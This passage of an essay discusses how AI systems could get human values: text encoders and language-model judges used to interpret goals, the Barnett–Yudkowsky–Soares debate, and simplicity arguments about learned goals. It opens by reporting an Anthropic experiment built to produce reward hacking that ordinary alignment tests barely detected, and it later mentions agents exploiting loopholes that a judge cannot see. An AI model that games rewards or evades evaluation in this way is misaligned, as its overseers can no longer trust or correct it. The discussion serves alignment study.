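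The experiment was designed to produce reward hacking, so it can't show how common reward hacking is in ordinary training. Anthropic's researchers do consider the experiment a plausible proxy for a training run in which a company made little effort to prevent the problem. The model's good behaviour elsewhere is also hard to interpret, because the researchers found that ordinary alignment tests barely detected that anything was wrong.

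Heavy reinforcement learning probably weakens the influence of human text, at least in some situations. This doesn't give a committee more freedom, because the training environments gain the influence that the text loses. Engineers can correct flaws in those environments more easily than flaws in the internet, but they have to find them first.

### Using text to interpret the goal

Developers can also reverse the roles, using RL or planning to produce the behaviour and a network trained on text to represent what people want. In the simplest version, people give the agent instructions in words. A text-trained encoder turns "take the red box to the door" into a list of numbers, which the agent receives along with its camera image. An agent trained on many instructions can accept a new one at any time. The list of numbers serves the same purpose as the task vector in a forward-backward system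 and has the same limit, since the agent will best handle instructions that resemble ones it has practised.

Alternatively, a language model could act as the judge. The warehouse managers could write a page about how the robot should treat people, and the judge would score a description of each shift against it. This avoids much of the difficulty of writing a reward function, because the managers could ask for courtesy without defining it in code. They could also change the page in an afternoon, but the robot would still have to retrain, because its value function would predict rewards based on the old page.

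Human associations still enter both arrangements through the interpretation of words, even though neither makes the robot imitate people. If the managers tell the robot to keep an eye on suspicious visitors, the encoder or judge will determine who counts as suspicious. The managers did not choose that standard, which comes from the text and carries all its prejudices.

A judge also has to remain reliable when a robot is trying to score well, and a robot that learns all its behaviour from the judge's scores needs much stronger RL than a language model does. One reader of *Foom & Doom 2* suggested that a language model judging by written standards would at least avoid absurdly literal readings of a goal, but conceded that the arrangement would fail once the agent was clever enough to find loopholes the judge couldn't see.

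### Unchosen values and usable concepts

Using human text appears to involve a trade-off. It gives a system values that nobody picked, but also the concepts people need to say what they want. A system without those values may also lack concepts such as consent, fairness or dignity. A committee that waited to choose the system's values could then find that it had no way to state its choice.

This problem is more serious for some values than for others. An agent that lived among people could learn a lot about distress from faces and cries, because distress helps to predict what people do next. But people make promises, give consent and transfer property largely in words, so a robot that had watched many handshakes without understanding speech would struggle to tell which were greetings and which sealed a sale.

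In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made it much easier to state human values. In a passage that *Foom & Doom 2* quotes, he pointed out that GPT-4 could follow basic instructions, tell moral from immoral actions fairly reliably, and generally do what he meant rather than what he literally asked. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long stressed how hard it is to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett thought a language model came close to being such a function, and that people could consult it directly. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

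Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that this misplaced the difficulty. He had always expected a very intelligent machine to predict human judgements well, but he considers it far harder to get something into a machine's preferences than into its predictions. Byrnes's watcher at the ice cream queue, for example, understands the man's wishes perfectly but doesn't share them.

His MIRI colleague Nate Soares questioned whether a language model had even solved the first task. If Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, a model can correctly say to call an ambulance. But Soares argued that answering many such questions correctly doesn't identify a goal that would still be good if a powerful system pursued it as hard as it could. Barnett replied that if ordinary people can identify such goals, GPT-4 nearly could too. Soares doubted that ordinary people can, at least directly.

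Others in the discussion reduced the disagreement to a line of code that queries a language model about what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side. A critic said a line of code could equally well dial a random telephone number and put the question to whoever answered. A defender of Barnett replied that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and have access to all its information.

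Another objection is that better concepts may not make a system more likely to learn the intended goal. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to specify in terms of what the system already knows, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. If the intended goal takes 100 bits and a harmful one takes 90, the harmful goal is about 1,000 times as likely. A system that has learned more about the world might need 50 fewer bits for each, but the gap would still be 10 bits and the odds would be the same. Better concepts would improve the odds only if they shortened the specification of the intended goal more than those of its rivals.

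This objection applies to systems that acquire their goals through training. It is weaker when engineers supply the goal separately, as with a planner's cost function, because it then doesn't matter which goal is simpler. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for designs that separate knowledge from goals. A planner containing a language model could accept a target stated in words, but engineers would still have to worry about plans that exploit the model's mistakes.

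Yudkowsky's distinction is hardest to apply to an ordinary language model. One participant asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them. The features for flattery suggest that the two aren't clearly separate, since the pattern that represents flattery also produces it. It might be difficult to remove the unwanted values from such a network without damaging the concepts.

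The trade-off is less strict in systems that learn from text without imitating it. Bengio's predictor treats a threat as something an author wrote, which it has to explain, and Byrnes's brain-like AI can learn about human flourishing from what people say without acquiring the goal of promoting it. If these designs work, a committee could have a system with the concepts but without the unchosen values. That system would also lack the decency that a language model picks up from its training text, and until someone supplied a goal, nothing in it would make it treat people well.

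Training text can also go out of date while a committee deliberates. A model trained only on writing from before 1960 would have read about many cases of sexual harassment but not seen the phrase, which came into use in the 1970s. A committee that took years to decide might settle on an idea that people had only just named. If the system used a fixed list of features, the engineers would have to add a new one and train again, whereas a system that understands language might need only a paragraph of explanation, as most people did when they first heard the term "sexual harassment".
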